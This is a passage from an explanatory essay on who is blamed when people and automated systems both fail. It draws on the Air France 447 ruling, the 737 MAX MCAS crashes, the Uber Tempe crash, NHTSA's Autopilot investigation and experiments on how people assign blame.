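The court found that each fault had contributed to the deaths in an "indirect but certain" way. That was enough, because under French law a company can be guilty of manslaughter through ordinary negligence even if it caused the death only indirectly. An individual who caused a death indirectly is guilty only if the fault was more serious.

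Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) reported that the court had held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This makes more sense as a statement about legal responsibility than about causes, because as a causal claim it would contradict the BEA's finding that the copilot's inputs destabilized the aircraft. A court can accept that the pilots flew badly and still hold the companies responsible for leaving them unprepared. In its list of faults, the court rejected only the defense's claim that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash.

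The six contributions may not all have been certain. The court thought a clear message about the failure would have let the crew react properly, but the monitoring copilot announced the loss of the speeds within 11 seconds without one. A message might still have pointed him to the right procedure and spared him a confusing list. The court also cited experts who believed the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, roughly its height when the captain returned, but the BEA thought recovery was doubtless impossible by then. The finding about training is easier to accept, because the crew had to do something by hand, at night and in turbulence, that they had never practiced at that altitude.

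Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus' company statement *AF447 Flight* (2026) points out that the ruling contradicts the dismissal of 2019 and the acquittal of 2023. The Court of Cassation reviews points of law and does not reweigh the evidence, but it could annul the ruling. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that another full trial was possible, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). News outlets had not reported a decision by early December 2026.

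In September 2026 another French court, the Paris criminal court, convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of the same offense over the 2014 crash of an Air Algérie flight in the Sahel, which killed 116 people. The court fined the airline €225,000 (France-Guyane, *Ouagadougou-Alger*, 2026). That accident also began with sensors that had probably iced up. The engines lost thrust, the autopilot held the altitude by raising the nose, and the crew did not recover from the stall.

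### Treating error as something to explain

The appeal court considered causes beyond the cockpit, as safety researchers have recommended for decades. Their general view, the systems approach, has several versions. It holds that an investigation should treat an operator's error as its starting point.

The psychologist James Reason, in his 1990 book *Human Error*, distinguished active failures, such as a pilot's wrong input, from latent conditions, such as a gap in training that may do no harm for years. He compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes in the slices line up. Sidney Dekker, a former airline pilot, argued that what people do usually makes sense to them at the time, given their knowledge and goals. An investigator who can't see why an action made sense needs to keep investigating, because a label such as "loss of situation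 awareness" doesn't explain the action.

The engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, anyone or anything that controls a process needs a picture of its state and feedback to keep that picture accurate. Accidents happen when the picture is wrong, even if no part has broken. The copilot of Flight 447 may well have believed he was flying too fast when he was flying too slowly, and feedback from the stall warning reinforced the wrong action. Leveson applies the same analysis to software, managers and regulators.

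Critics reply that this reasoning can leave nobody responsible. If the copilot's circumstances explain what he did, then budgets and deadlines presumably explain what the training manager did, and so on for everyone else involved. An investigator who excuses the copilot because of his circumstances but condemns the manager without looking at hers is being inconsistent.

The usual answer is that explaining an action doesn't excuse it, and that safety investigators leave the question of blame to others. Reason also allowed for blame, and recommended asking whether a similarly qualified person might well have made the same mistake in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual achieves little. By that standard, the crew of Flight 447 deserve little blame for doubting the first stall warnings, since nearly every other crew had done so, but their failure to stop the climb is harder to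 excuse. The 2026 convictions show that looking further back for causes can also increase the number of people held responsible for an accident.

Critics also say that an investigation like this has no natural stopping point. The BEA made 41 safety recommendations after Flight 447, ranging from high-altitude stall training to buoys that would help searchers estimate where wreckage has drifted. The buoys could not have saved anyone on board. A list that long also gives regulators little idea what to do first. Reason himself wrote in 1997 that the search for remote causes might have gone too far.

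One reasonable view is that investigators should stop tracing causes at the point where someone has the power to make a useful change, and should say openly that this stopping point is a choice. But there is little evidence about which methods help them find the best changes. Young, who favors the systems approach, notes that most investigators still prefer familiar tools such as fault trees. Researchers have often tested the newer methods by applying them to finished reports, which can't show whether a method would have led the original investigators to better evidence.

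### The Boeing 737 MAX

On Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and a pilot put the aircraft into a stall. On the two 737 MAX flights that crashed, the automation repeatedly pushed the nose down, but people still argued about whether the pilots were to blame.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to lift the nose when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which lowered the nose in that situation by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The final version could do this repeatedly, moving the tail by 2.5 degrees each time. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS.

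On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS lowered the nose, and the captain raised it again. This happened more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer, who corrected less strongly. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The same fault had occurred on the same aircraft the day before. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and flew on to Jakarta. Boeing pointed to this flight after the accident, and in November 2018 Boeing and the FAA told pilots that an existing procedure covered the problem. That response relied on the operator explanation, since it left the software unchanged and expected crews to do better. The following month the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause as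 many as 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the stabilizer motor, as the FAA had directed. But they had left the engines at takeoff power, and at that speed the forces on the tail were too great for them to move the stabilizer back by hand. They apparently switched the motor on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

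Two months later Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House transportation committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have handled both situations. The crew that reached Jakarta shows that a good outcome was possible, but it doesn't show that regulators could count on one, which the design of MCAS required.

Regulators rate each possible failure by its consequences, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. A "major" failure may happen up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds to an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight, and rated the failure as major. That rating made it acceptable to rely on one sensor. If pilots didn't respond as assumed, the same failure could be catastrophic.

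Suppose a failure happens as often as the "major" category allows, and that one crew in 100 handles it badly enough to crash. That gives one crash in 10 million flight hours, which is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To stay within the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could crash. The European regulator likewise accepted a rating of "major" for the loss of airspeed readings on the A330, and the BEA concluded that the rating's assumptions about pilots had not held on Flight 447.

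Boeing had reason to doubt its assumption about how pilots would respond. A House committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses had left out the other effects of a failed sensor. On both accident flights, these included a shaking control column and airspeed readings that disagreed.

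Indonesia's investigators named a wider range of causes than Ethiopia's. Indonesia's final report on Lion Air listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor, the assumptions about pilots, a badly calibrated replacement part, missing entries in the maintenance log, and the crew's difficulties with hand flying and teamwork. Ethiopia's report, published in 2022, attributed the crash of Flight 302 to MCAS and the faulty sensor data. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but said the crew could have recovered if they had handled the situation properly. The BEA also thought the report said too little about the crew. The Ethiopian and American positions each suited a domestic interest, since the Ethiopian government owns the airline and Boeing is an American company. That doesn't make either position wrong, but it is a good reason to read other countries' comments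 alongside the main report.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. When the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, it required changes to the software and the training. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can no longer move the tail further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the control column. Pilots must also train for an MCAS failure in a simulator before they fly the aircraft. Boeing had worked hard to avoid this requirement and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators imposed it.

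The software change would almost certainly have prevented both crashes, because in each case only one of the two sensors was wrong. It is less certain that the training would have prevented them. Even with the software change, though, a failed sensor can still make the control column shake and the airspeed readings conflict, and the crew will have to fly the aircraft while this is happening.

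## Who gets blamed when person and machine both fail

Most people decide who was to blame for an accident long before investigators finish, often based on a news report. Elish argued that this early blame tends to fall on the operator, but she relied on a few well-known accidents. Other researchers have since described invented accidents to people and asked whom they blame. In most of these experiments, people blamed the operator more than the machine, though it is harder to settle whether the operator deserved it.

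### What a moral crumple zone is

A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing to absorb the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, as Elish defined it, responsibility is "misattributed to a human actor who had limited control" over an automated system. This protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

A moral crumple zone is an operator who had limited control and whom people hold more responsible than that control warrants. An operator who had full control and gets full blame is not a moral crumple zone, and neither is a powerless operator whom nobody blames. Since misplaced blame is part of the definition, the label can't serve as evidence that the blame is misplaced. Anyone who applies the label first has to establish how much control the operator had.

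Elish distinguished moral crumple zones, which can form without anyone intending it, from scapegoating, in which somebody usually chooses to shift the blame. Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug. If the hospital's manager knows the software was faulty but tells reporters that the nurse made a mistake, the nurse is a scapegoat. But the nurse may well be blamed even if nobody lies, for example because the hospital's incident form has a box for the staff member involved and none for the software version.

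Elish thought aviation rules worked in a similar way. For decades, US regulations have made the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, although software now does much of the flying. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, the autopilot has not malfunctioned under those rules, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

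She thought it reasonable to hold people, including operators, accountable, because machines cannot answer to society for what they do. But she complained that "human error" generally refers to the operator's error and leaves out the designer's.

### A test of control

Three questions help to separate justified blame from a moral crumple zone:

1. Did the operator know that something was wrong, or have a fair chance to find out?
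2. Could the operator have acted in time?
3. Did the operator have the authority to act, under both the machine's design and the employer's rules?

If all three answers are yes, the operator had control and can fairly be blamed for using it badly. If any answer is no, the operator deserves less blame, unless the operator's own choices are the reason for the no. For example, a driver who falls asleep after deciding to drive all night cannot brake in time, but most people would still blame the driver for the crash.

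The technicians who operated the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, clearly lacked control. The machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. According to Elish, when a technician typed certain commands quickly, a software error could make the machine release radiation while the screen indicated that it had not delivered the dose. Technicians then gave the patient more. They had the authority to stop, but they could learn of the malfunction only from patients who said they felt pain. A complaint gave a technician some reason for suspicion, so what the technician could be expected to know could change between doses.

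The technicians did not become a moral crumple zone. A 1986 New York Times headline attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake". Elish expected moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicized accident. She noted that these accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after inquiries had already assigned fault to the manufacturer.

Blaming the person is clearly justified in one scenario that Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) used in their experiments. A car is driving itself on a safe course, and the person in it has the job of correcting its mistakes. The person takes over and steers into a pedestrian whom the car would have missed. The car made no mistake. The person had the authority to override it and, if the view of the road was clear, knew enough to see that leaving it alone would avoid the collision.

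Most accidents fall somewhere between these two explanations. The crew at Three Mile Island knew something was wrong but had a misleading panel. The pilots of Flight 447 had usable information but had never practiced for the situation.

### Drivers and cars that both make a mistake

Awad and colleagues were mainly interested in crashes where both the person and the machine fail. They described cars in which a primary driver drove and a secondary driver monitored the first and could override it. In some versions a person drove and a machine monitored, and in others the roles were reversed. The primary driver stayed on a course toward a pedestrian, the secondary driver did not swerve, and the pedestrian died. Participants, all US residents, rated how much they blamed the person and the machine on separate 100-point scales. For the machine, they rated either the car or its maker.

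| Study | Participants | Scenario | Extra blame for the person, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Both drivers fail to avoid a pedestrian | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | The same | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Both fail to swerve from five pedestrians toward one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 online workers | A mock news article about a crash like the first | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people, nationally representative | The same mock news article | 2.6 |

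Participants blamed the person more in every study, but the gap varied a lot. Studies 4 and 5 used the same article, so the drop in the gap from 10.7 points to 2.6 probably reflects differences between the participants. The smaller gap is the better estimate for the American public. In that study, participants gave the machine about 66 points of blame and the person about 68, so they blamed the machine almost as much as the person.

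Awad and colleagues warned that juries might excuse carmakers when both driver and car are at fault, and that federal safety rules might be needed to compensate. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for that warning. The first study provides stronger support. It included cars with two machine drivers, and each machine scored 68 points on average. When a person was the secondary driver, the machine driving the car scored only 57 for the same mistake. When a person drove and the machine monitored, the machine scored 53.

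Some of that drop may be reasonable. If both drivers are machines, nobody in the car shares the fault, and people may hold the maker responsible for the whole failure. But the machine's mistake is just as serious when the person in the driver's seat is also careless.

When only the secondary driver made a mistake, as when the person steered into the pedestrian, participants blamed that driver far more than the other. Whether the driver at fault was a person or a machine made no reliable difference.

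### Handovers from machine to person

In the 2022 law review article *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested people eligible for jury service in the United States. In his first study, 30 people read 16 short accident reports in which a car's AI prompted the driver to take over and an accident followed. Participants rated who was at fault on a single scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI").

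On a scale from blaming the driver to blaming the AI, the average rating was 12.5. It was similar when the top of the scale was the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that created it (15.4), with 30 new participants each time. Blaming the driver makes sense in the reports where the driver had held the wheel for half an hour or more before the accident. In others, the accident came within moments of the driver taking the wheel. But every report averaged below 28 when the choice was between the driver and the AI, so participants mostly blamed the driver even when there was very little time.

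Another 35 people answered separate questions about fault, blame, cause and legal liability, and their answers were virtually identical across the questions. If real jurors also fail to distinguish these questions, a finding that the driver's late reaction helped to cause a crash could decide who pays.

Avery thought that moral judgments influence judgments about causes. He cited an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving the receptionist with none. Only the assistant is allowed to take one. Participants said that the professor had caused the shortage and the assistant had not. By the same reasoning, people who think that a machine can't do anything morally wrong may see it as less of a cause.

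His next study gave 130 participants a scenario in which a court's AI recommended bail of $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man, when $5,000 was more usual, and the judge agreed. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Auditors later suspected racial bias. On a scale of blame from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), the average rating was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when it was a human.

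The judge in this story passes the test of control because he or she had to review every case, could not rely on the recommendation alone, and had the final say. So participants were not obviously wrong to blame the judge more than the AI. The difference between the two advisers is more interesting, since the judge did the same thing in both versions. A human expert who gives biased advice has done something wrong, and participants may have thought that software can't do wrong.

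Avery then repeated the AI version with 80 people and gave half a summary of research on how handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. Those who received the summary averaged 49.4, close to an even split, compared with 38.3 for the others. This suggests that people blame operators partly because they don't know how hard it is to take over. But the summary stated plainly that handovers set the recipient up for failure, which came close to telling participants the answer. The effect might also be smaller in a trial, where the other side would bring its own expert.

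### Crashes the driver could hardly avoid

If people based blame on control, they would blame a driver less when they thought the driver was less able to prevent the crash. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* with 250 licensed drivers, 12 of whom they later excluded for failing attention checks. Each read one of five versions of a story in which a car drives itself successfully for a long time, then reaches a situation it can't handle and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver doesn't take over, and the car crashes.

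The driver was paying full attention in one version and was distracted, briefly or for longer, in the others. Some of the distracted drivers had chosen to look for a podcast or read the news on the car's screen, while others had drifted into thoughts about dinner or a holiday.

Participants understood that distraction made the driver less aware of the road and less able to take control. But their ratings of the driver's ability had no significant effect on how responsible they held the driver. In the researchers' statistical model, responsibility ratings on a 100-point scale were about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Distracted drivers got more blame than attentive ones, but it made no significant difference whether they had chosen the distraction or their minds had wandered.

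The title says that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid" these crashes, which is stronger than anything in the stories. Beckers and colleagues deliberately did not state that it was too late to act, and left participants to judge that for themselves, because they wanted to describe typical behavior without suggesting an answer. Some participants may therefore have thought a better driver would have coped.

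### When people blame the machine more

Some experiments appear to show the reverse. In work led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University, participants read about crashes of cars that share control with a driver. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports that participants assigned more blame when the automation had caused the crash than when the driver had. They also judged crashes caused by the automation more severe and thought the victims should get more compensation. Liu's team suggested that such crashes provoke stronger negative feelings, which increase blame.

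This conflicts less with the other results than it seems to, because Liu's team compared two different crashes, while Awad and colleagues compared two parties to the same crash. Suppose people give a machine 80 points of blame when it alone makes a mistake and a driver 70 when the driver alone does. When both make a mistake, they give the driver 60 and the machine 50. Liu's team would conclude that these people blame machines more (80 against 70), while Awad and colleagues would conclude that they blame drivers more (60 against 50).

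Some disagreement remains. Awad and colleagues also looked at crashes where only one party was at fault, and found no reliable difference in blame between people and machines. Differences in the two teams' participants or crash descriptions may explain the disagreement. Awad and colleagues noted that more emotional details can skew judgments, which is relevant because Liu's explanation depends on emotion.

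Other features of the experiments probably affect the size of the gap. Avery mostly used a single scale, so participants could blame the AI more only by blaming the driver less, whereas in Awad's studies they could blame both heavily. In Avery's car study and in Beckers', the machine also told the driver to take over at some point before the crash, which reminds readers that taking over was the driver's job. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which blame shifted to the car or its maker when the driver could not override the car.

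### Blame and the level of automation

Those earlier studies suggest that operators should get less blame as machines do more. Recent work supports this only in part.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 participants. The researchers described a harmful lending mistake by a two-member team at a bank, such as discriminating against applicants, without indicating which member was at fault. The team paired a person with either an AI or a second person. Participants held the first person 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the partner was an AI. This happened even when participants imagined being that person themselves, so a wish to blame somebody else can't explain it.

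The best-fitting explanation was that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose what it did. Their views on whether an AI has a mind did not account for the effect. If Nyilasy and colleagues are right, people will blame AI systems more as they come to seem more independent. *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) describes a robot experiment with a similar result. Participants blamed a robot about as much as the surroundings when the researchers presented it as non-autonomous, and almost as much as a human when they presented it as autonomous. But in another study the paper cites, people assigned more responsibility to partners who seemed to have less agency.

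In a 2023 study of automated cars, Siming Zhai and colleagues found that people held the human less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because they thought the human had less control. A year later, the same researchers found that people still held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, because they expected the occupants to foresee that harm was possible.

Operators may judge themselves in the same way. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine ambulances that drove themselves without needing the crew to touch the wheel or pedals. When asked who would be most responsible for a crash on a non-emergency trip, 21 chose the crew on board, 8 the driving system or its maker, and 5 the fire department. For emergency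 runs, the numbers were 19, 9 and 6.

The survey was small and gave no details of the crash or of whether the crew could have intervened. But most of the staff named the crew, even though a paramedic treating a patient in the back of a self-driving ambulance would fail at least the first two questions of the control test. They may have been thinking of professional duty. One respondent would refuse to turn the system on if drivers could be held responsible for its crashes.

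### The case that people blame operators too much

The tendency to blame the operator is arguably an error, because blame should match control, and automation reduces the operator's control without an equal reduction in blame. Beckers and colleagues provide the best evidence that blame does not fall to match. Avery's summary of the research on handovers suggests that the cause is ignorance, in which case better information could correct the error.

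One weakness of the argument is that it covers only the last few seconds. A driver who starts reading the news gives up control they had a minute earlier, and can deserve blame for that choice even if nobody could have reacted in time afterward. This would explain why participants blamed distracted drivers more even though they thought them less able to act. It doesn't explain why drivers whose minds had wandered got about as much blame as those who had picked up a distraction, since people don't choose to daydream. That result is the hardest to defend, although the researchers doubted whether participants had properly taken in the difference between the two.

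Another problem is that Beckers and colleagues deliberately left the word "responsible" broad enough to cover legal, moral and causal responsibility, as well as the duties of a role. A participant who called the driver responsible may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job, which was true. The experiments also have no correct score to compare the answers with, so they can show that blame stays the same when ability falls, but not how much blame a particular driver deserves.

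### The case that operators deserve the blame

On the opposing view, operators take on a duty to watch the system when they use it, and they deserve blame if they don't. Many of Beckers' participants reasoned this way. They wrote that the driver had made a voluntary commitment by buying or driving such a car, that the manual explained what it required, and that drivers should expect the automation to fail sometimes. Similarly, we blame a lifeguard who looks at a phone for failing to keep watch, even if it is too late to save the swimmer by the time the lifeguard looks up.

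The usual reply is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people can't watch an uneventful display effectively for long. A pool that gave its lifeguards eight-hour shifts without a break would share the blame for a drowning. Owners of partly automated cars who find supervision impossible can switch the system off and drive, but employees whose job is to supervise a machine often can't switch it off. The argument from consent is therefore much stronger against private drivers than against pilots, safety drivers or ambulance crews.

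It also assumes that people know what they are agreeing to. Of Beckers' 250 participants, 201 had rarely or never driven a partly automated car. Someone who has never tried to supervise one for two hours may sincerely promise to pay attention and be wrong about whether they can.

The other defense of blaming operators is that it keeps them alert. Stedtler and Leventi describe a theory from social psychology that blame evolved to control other people's behavior and enforce cooperation. If drivers knew the car would always be blamed, some would stop watching. Awad and colleagues raised the same worry, and suggested that people might even leave a machine's mistake uncorrected so that the machine would be blamed.

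However, blame can only deter choices. It may stop a driver from looking for a podcast, but it can't stop the driver's mind from wandering. Kroll and colleagues would generally assume that operators act in good faith and judge as well as they can with the information they have. If most do, more blame will add little, because they are already trying. Some don't, as the text messages before the Chatsworth train collision show.

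Blaming operators heavily also has drawbacks. It discourages them from reporting their mistakes, which is why accident investigators avoid it. It may also reduce the pressure on manufacturers to improve their designs, though people can blame a driver more without blaming the carmaker less. The deterrence argument depends on blame making operators more careful before an accident, which these experiments didn't test. They measured what people thought after reading about one.

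## Driver assistance: the inattentive driver and the system that allows inattention

The experiments on blame used invented crashes, so nobody could check how much control the driver had. Cars with driver assistance log their speed, steering and braking, and some film the driver, so investigators can often work out what the driver and the system were each doing in the last few seconds before a crash. People still disagree about who is responsible. Carmakers say that drivers who switch the system on have agreed to supervise it, so a driver who crashes while looking at a phone is to blame. Critics say that the design and even the names of some systems encourage drivers to stop watching the road.

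Often both sides accept that the driver wasn't watching. They disagree about whether the maker should have expected this and designed for it.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Unlike driver assistance, the software was meant to drive without help eventually. But Uber expected it to make mistakes and employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. Her job was much like that of a driver using a Level 2 system.

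The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified Herzberg as the SUV approached at about 44 mph:

| Seconds before impact | What the software registered |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle, at first standing still, then traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first standing still, then traveling along the next lane |
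| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the SUV's lane; the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the SUV's path, too close to steer around |
| 0.2 | The same; the software sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily toward the SUV's lane, but the software kept treating her as a newly detected object. Uber's programmers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although its operators sometimes encountered them and Uber trained operators to expect them.

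Automatic braking might have made up for this, but Uber had restricted it. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems' radars would interfere, and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed the SUV to below 10 mph in the other 3. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British group, also found that the standard car would have avoided the pedestrian or slowed a lot.

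Uber's own software could brake hard too, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. The software gave the operator no warning during that second. If it could no longer prevent the collision afterward, it only slowed the SUV gradually. When the delay began, the SUV was about 73 feet from Herzberg, judging by its recorded speeds, and police brake tests imply that it could have stopped in about 68 feet. With full braking then, the collision would have been avoided or happened at a much lower speed.

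Uber relied on Vasquez to cover these gaps, but the camera inside the car showed that she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking toward the bottom of the center console. According to the NTSB, she had put her phone there. A television show was streaming on her account for the whole trip. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and reached the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

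### One probable cause and several contributors

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

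Uber had made inattention more likely. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so she was used to the trip going smoothly.

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who writes on human factors, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself. He says so many routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and he finds it inexplicable that the NTSB discussed this correctly and then named the supervisor as the cause. He is right that Uber could have predicted some loss of attention. But his argument explains a wandering mind better than it explains streaming a show, and Vasquez could have left the phone in her bag. By the test of control used for moral crumple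 zones, she deserves substantial blame. Uber does too, since it had more time to think about the risk than she did.

The NTSB's choice of probable cause had little influence on its remedies. All six of its recommendations went to organizations, two each to NHTSA and Arizona and one each to Uber and an association of state vehicle regulators. Uber had already put a second operator back in its cars, installed a camera that alerted operators and supervisors when someone looked away for several seconds, and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It had also stopped the software from discarding an object's history. Some of these changes add automation and others add human supervision, so Uber did not have to choose between blaming the operator and blaming the automation to fix the problem.

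The criminal courts dealt only with Vasquez, because prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. They charged her with negligent homicide, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said that she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone beside her. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether this was true. If it was, Vasquez was still looking away from the road, but Uber would bear more responsibility.

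### How misuse can reveal a defect

The NTSB can only make recommendations, but NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect. A recall can therefore depend on whether a system can be defective when the driver was misusing it.

NHTSA's answer goes back to a 1975 court case over wheels that had broken on some General Motors pickups. The company blamed owners for overloading the trucks. The federal appeals court held that a part can be defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, including failures from owner abuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. It wrote that the law also protects an owner "who is lackadaisical". The regulator doesn't need to identify an engineering fault, because the record of failures can be enough to show a defect.

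NHTSA (2016) applied this reasoning to automated driving in a September bulletin. It warned that a system that lets drivers hand over control may pose an unreasonable risk if it doesn't adequately account for distracted drivers having to take control back. NHTSA compared such a system to an unusual gear lever that makes drivers think the car is in park when it isn't. A driver who gets out of a rolling car has made a mistake, but the lever needs to be changed if many drivers make the same one.

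The bulletin was only guidance, and it did not make carmakers responsible for every misuse. A carmaker can easily foresee that drivers will glance at their phones. It is less clear how much a carmaker must do about a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor, or one who climbs into the back seat. The argument therefore depends mostly on what counts as "foreseeable", and both sides need evidence about what ordinary drivers do.

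### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA gathered much of that evidence on Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers within a lane and controls speed. It opened an investigation in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles stopped at earlier accidents.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (June 2022) examined 16 crashes at such scenes. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, but every car had detected hands on the wheel. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact, and four of those gave none at all. The drivers had apparently satisfied the system's checks without watching the road.

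Tesla's main check on drivers' attention at the time was whether the steering wheel detected a hand. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a message, and so could be inattentive without ignoring repeated warnings. NHTSA wrote that misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the 956 crashes the agency reviewed before closing the investigation. In each, someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was not fully engaged or was unrelated to the crash. In the largest remaining group, 211 Teslas drove into a vehicle, person or object ahead, killing 14 people.

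NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 of those frontal crashes. The time was at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was 10 seconds or more. At 65 mph, a car covers almost 480 feet in 5 seconds. The hazard was visible for less than 2 seconds in only 8 crashes.

These numbers can support either explanation. A driver who could see the hazard for a long time had a fair chance to brake, which supports the operator explanation. But if so many drivers missed that chance while meeting the system's requirements, the requirements were probably too weak. The crash reports alone can't show how often the same drivers would have looked away in a car without Autopilot.

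NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and concluded that Tesla was an outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate in a wide range of conditions. Autopilot also resisted the driver's attempts to steer and switched off its automatic steering if the driver pushed harder. Other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed by themselves. In 111 crashes, the driver may have switched off the automatic steering without realizing it, while the car kept controlling its speed. Of the 55 such crashes NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened within 5 seconds of the override. These crashes are closer to a failure of feedback than to ordinary inattention, because the driver may have been touching the wheel and still not known whether the car was steering.

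NHTSA also criticized the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, while rivals use words such as "assist". In a 2019 survey by Eric Teoh of the IIHS, the insurers' research group, 48 percent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with a system called Autopilot, compared with a third or fewer for each of four other names. This is good evidence that the name misleads people who know nothing else about the system. Owners also have a manual, on-screen warnings and their own experience, so the effect on them may be smaller. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department found that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had been deceptive.

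### The recall and whether it worked

According to webBikeWorld, Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars in December 2023 but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. It described the defect as Autopilot controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". In that description, drivers misused the system, but the design still needed fixing.

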